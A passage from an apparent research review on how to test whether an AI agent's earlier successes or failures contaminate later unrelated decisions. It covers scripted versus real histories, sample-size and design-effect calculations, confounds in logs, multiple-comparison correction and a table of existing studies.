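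*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) used a similar scheme for moral choices. A model played a character called Alex, who had to decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt described an earlier good, neutral or bad deed by Alex. If the model is more honest after the good deed than after the neutral one, it is acting consistently. If it is less honest, it is treating the good deed as a license to be selfish. More honesty after the bad deed than after the neutral one would suggest compensation. The researchers also rotated the answer labels so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. But Alex's past is evidence about how Alex would act, so a model that plays the part well should take it into account.

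A test for contamination should use the agent's normal instructions and never mention streaks or fallacies, because the wording of the prompt can create or remove an effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models showed some classic psychological effects only when the prompt named the experiment, and one sentence about the model's persona could erase or reverse an effect.

### Real and scripted histories

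Researchers often write the earlier episode themselves, which gives them full control over its content. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with agents' own work in their experiment on tools that had changed without notice. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded less often than agents with valid experience. The gap was 54 percentage points when the agents had done the earlier task themselves, but only 11 when the researchers had written a history in which the agent checked its result.

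The agents copied the check from the written history. When the history included it, 84% looked at the stored result of their new action, compared with 30% after their own earlier work. With the check removed from the history, only 17% looked. A scripted invoice task could cause the same problem. If it shows the agent rereading every line, the agent may be unusually careful in the later code review, whether the payment succeeded or failed.

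Fabricated tool histories also don't work with every model. Claude Fable 5's safety layer blocked them, so Xiao and Yu had to leave that model out of this part of their study. In a smaller experiment, they let agents run their own searches but rigged the first pages of results to lead toward a dead end. Many agents finished before they reached an ordinary page of results, and the ones that continued may not have been typical.

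Researchers can avoid both problems by copying a real session just before the agent receives its result, then giving the copies different results. The agent has done the work itself, and the researchers invent only the message that reports the result. If they exclude any sessions, such as those in which the agent never submitted a payment, they should do so before the copies receive their results.

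When an agent uses stored memory, the researcher also needs to control which records it retrieves. *FocusMem* (2026) replaced up to three retrieved records with records from unrelated tasks, and fixed the replacements before the evaluation began. A contamination test could make the same kind of replacement, using two versions of each unrelated record that differ only in the outcome.

### How many decisions a test needs

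A test has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For a comparison of two rates at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses an approximation of this kind. Under this formula, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% requires about 1,600 decisions per arm. Detecting a shift to 60% requires about 400, while detecting a shift to 52% requires nearly 10,000.

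The test needs far fewer decisions when the code changes are borderline. A shift in log-odds that raises a 50% rejection rate to 55% would raise a 95% rate only to 95.9%, and detecting that smaller increase takes about 9,000 decisions per arm. Clear cases are still useful for measuring mistakes.

These numbers assume that every decision is independent, which is not true when the agent reviews the same code change many times. If there are m results per item and the correlation between results from one item is ρ, the effective sample is the total divided by

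1 + (m − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. Sid-Ali had 8,387 bias scores from 63 items, or about 133 per item, and estimated ρ at 0.066. The design effect is therefore almost 10, and the scores were worth only about 870 independent ones. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 runs per task gave design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, 13 runs were worth barely more than one.

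More runs can't make up for too few items, because the effective sample from k items never exceeds k/ρ, however large m becomes. With ρ = 0.066, 21 code changes are equivalent to at most 318 independent decisions, whereas 250 code changes with ten runs each would give an effective sample of about 1,600 per arm. Using every change in both arms also helps, because differences in code quality cancel out and ρ reflects only how much the effect varies from one change to another.

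Showing that a failure matters more in one domain than in another takes a larger sample than showing that it matters in one domain, because the estimate of each effect has its own error. Detecting a difference of five points between two effects takes about 3,100 independent decisions in each of four groups, which is four times the total needed to detect a single effect of the same size.

Collecting hundreds of suitable code changes will probably be harder than covering the cost of the test. Nakayashiki paid $298 for about 90,000 decisions. At that price, 1,600 decisions in each of the 12 combinations would cost a little over $60, though full agent sessions would cost more than short prompts.

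### Why ordinary logs mislead

A company might hope to skip the experiment and look in its logs for what agents did after successes and failures. But tasks differ in difficulty, and that alone can produce apparent streaks. Suppose half of an agent's sessions contain easy tasks, which it completes 90% of the time, and half contain hard ones, which it completes 30% of the time. No outcome affects any other. The log will still show

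P(success | previous success) = (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) / 0.6 = 75%

P(success | previous failure) = (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.4 = 37.5%

The gap of 37.5 points comes entirely from mixing easy and hard sessions. Calculating the rates separately for each session would remove it, but would introduce a bias in the opposite direction, which Miller and Sanjurjo found in short sequences of coin flips.

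Wang and colleagues measured how misleading such comparisons can be. In ordinary ALFWorld runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of the text. This gap is more than 33 points, whereas inserted failures lowered success by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns did. The figures aren't directly comparable because at most three failures were inserted, but hard tasks and long, unsuccessful runs probably explain much of the larger gap.

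A change in how much money an agent has can also be mistaken for a streak effect. When GPT-4.1 played a middle-income gambler, it bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses, which Dubedy considered consistent with the hot-hand fallacy. But a player who has just won also has more money to bet, which could explain the larger bets.

### Registration, missing answers and opposite effects

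The 12 combinations allow six comparisons of success with failure, one for each of the three levels of relatedness with and without the statement of independence. If there is no real effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on.

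Registration means publishing the hypotheses, materials and analysis plan before collecting the data, so that nobody can choose the comparison afterward. Nakayashiki also simulated the planned analysis in advance. With no true effect, an ordinary t test gave a false positive in up to 10.6% of simulations, so Nakayashiki required a second test, which reduced the rate to at most 0.6%. In simulations with 256 worlds, the analysis detected a true effect of ten points in one model 97% of the time if the model's choices varied little for other reasons, but only 56% of the time if they varied more.

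Testing several models shows whether a result is specific to one, but a dozen models are a small sample of all models. *GYROval* (2026) reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, statistical tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. It is safer to report each model separately and limit the conclusion to the models tested.

Missing answers can hide or create an effect. Suppose 7% of the answers in each arm are unusable, and the agent sends code back in 55% of the usable answers after a failure and 50% after a success. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the true effect could be from −2 to +12 percentage points. Nakayashiki allowed only the names of the two tools as answers and lost only 22 of about 90,000 answers. In Xiao and Yu's study, agents could decline to choose between conflicting documents, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of trials in one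 experiment.

Opposite effects are easy to miss because they cancel in an average. If a failure makes the agent ten points stricter about half of the code changes and ten points more lenient about the rest, the average of Δᵢ is zero. Averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs doesn't solve this, because chance alone makes every estimate differ from zero. A better method is to divide the runs of each code change into two halves, estimate the effect in each half, and multiply the two estimates. Errors in the two halves are independent, so

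average of (estimate 1 × estimate 2) ≈ average of Δᵢ²

In the example this is 0.01, so the typical size of the effect is its square root, ten points. The same calculation works across models. One of Sid-Ali's models, Qwen3 4B, moved in the opposite direction from the average.

### How the existing studies compare

No study published by early December 2026 seems to meet all of these conditions. The table lists the studies that come closest, along with others whose controls would be useful in such a test.

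| Study | What the researchers varied | What they controlled | What keeps it from isolating contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakayashiki | Outcome of an earlier run and the lesson in memory | Earlier decision, tool records, irrelevant and swapped lessons | The later decision concerned the same task |
| Zheng | Random picture before each investment | Investment task | The picture was not an outcome of the model's own work |
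| Sid-Ali | Mix of earlier verdicts | Test items, number of verdicts, fresh-context baseline | The content of the earlier items changed with the verdicts |
| Wang and colleagues | Failed or neutral turns | Environment, remaining actions, number of tokens | The failures belonged to the same task |
| Xiao and Yu | Dead-end or neutral searches | Question, documents, approximate length | The searches concerned the same question |
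| La Cava and Tagarelli | Good, neutral or bad earlier deed | Later choice, order of labels | The deed was evidence about the character |
| Froger and colleagues | Fresh or shared session | Tasks and grading | Earlier outcomes were not random |

Nakayashiki's experiment would need the fewest changes to test for contamination. The earlier run, its random outcome and the model's lesson could stay as they are, but in the new session the model would review a code change instead of choosing between the same two tools. A lesson about the tools would be irrelevant to the code, so any difference between the reviews after a success and those after a failure would be contamination.
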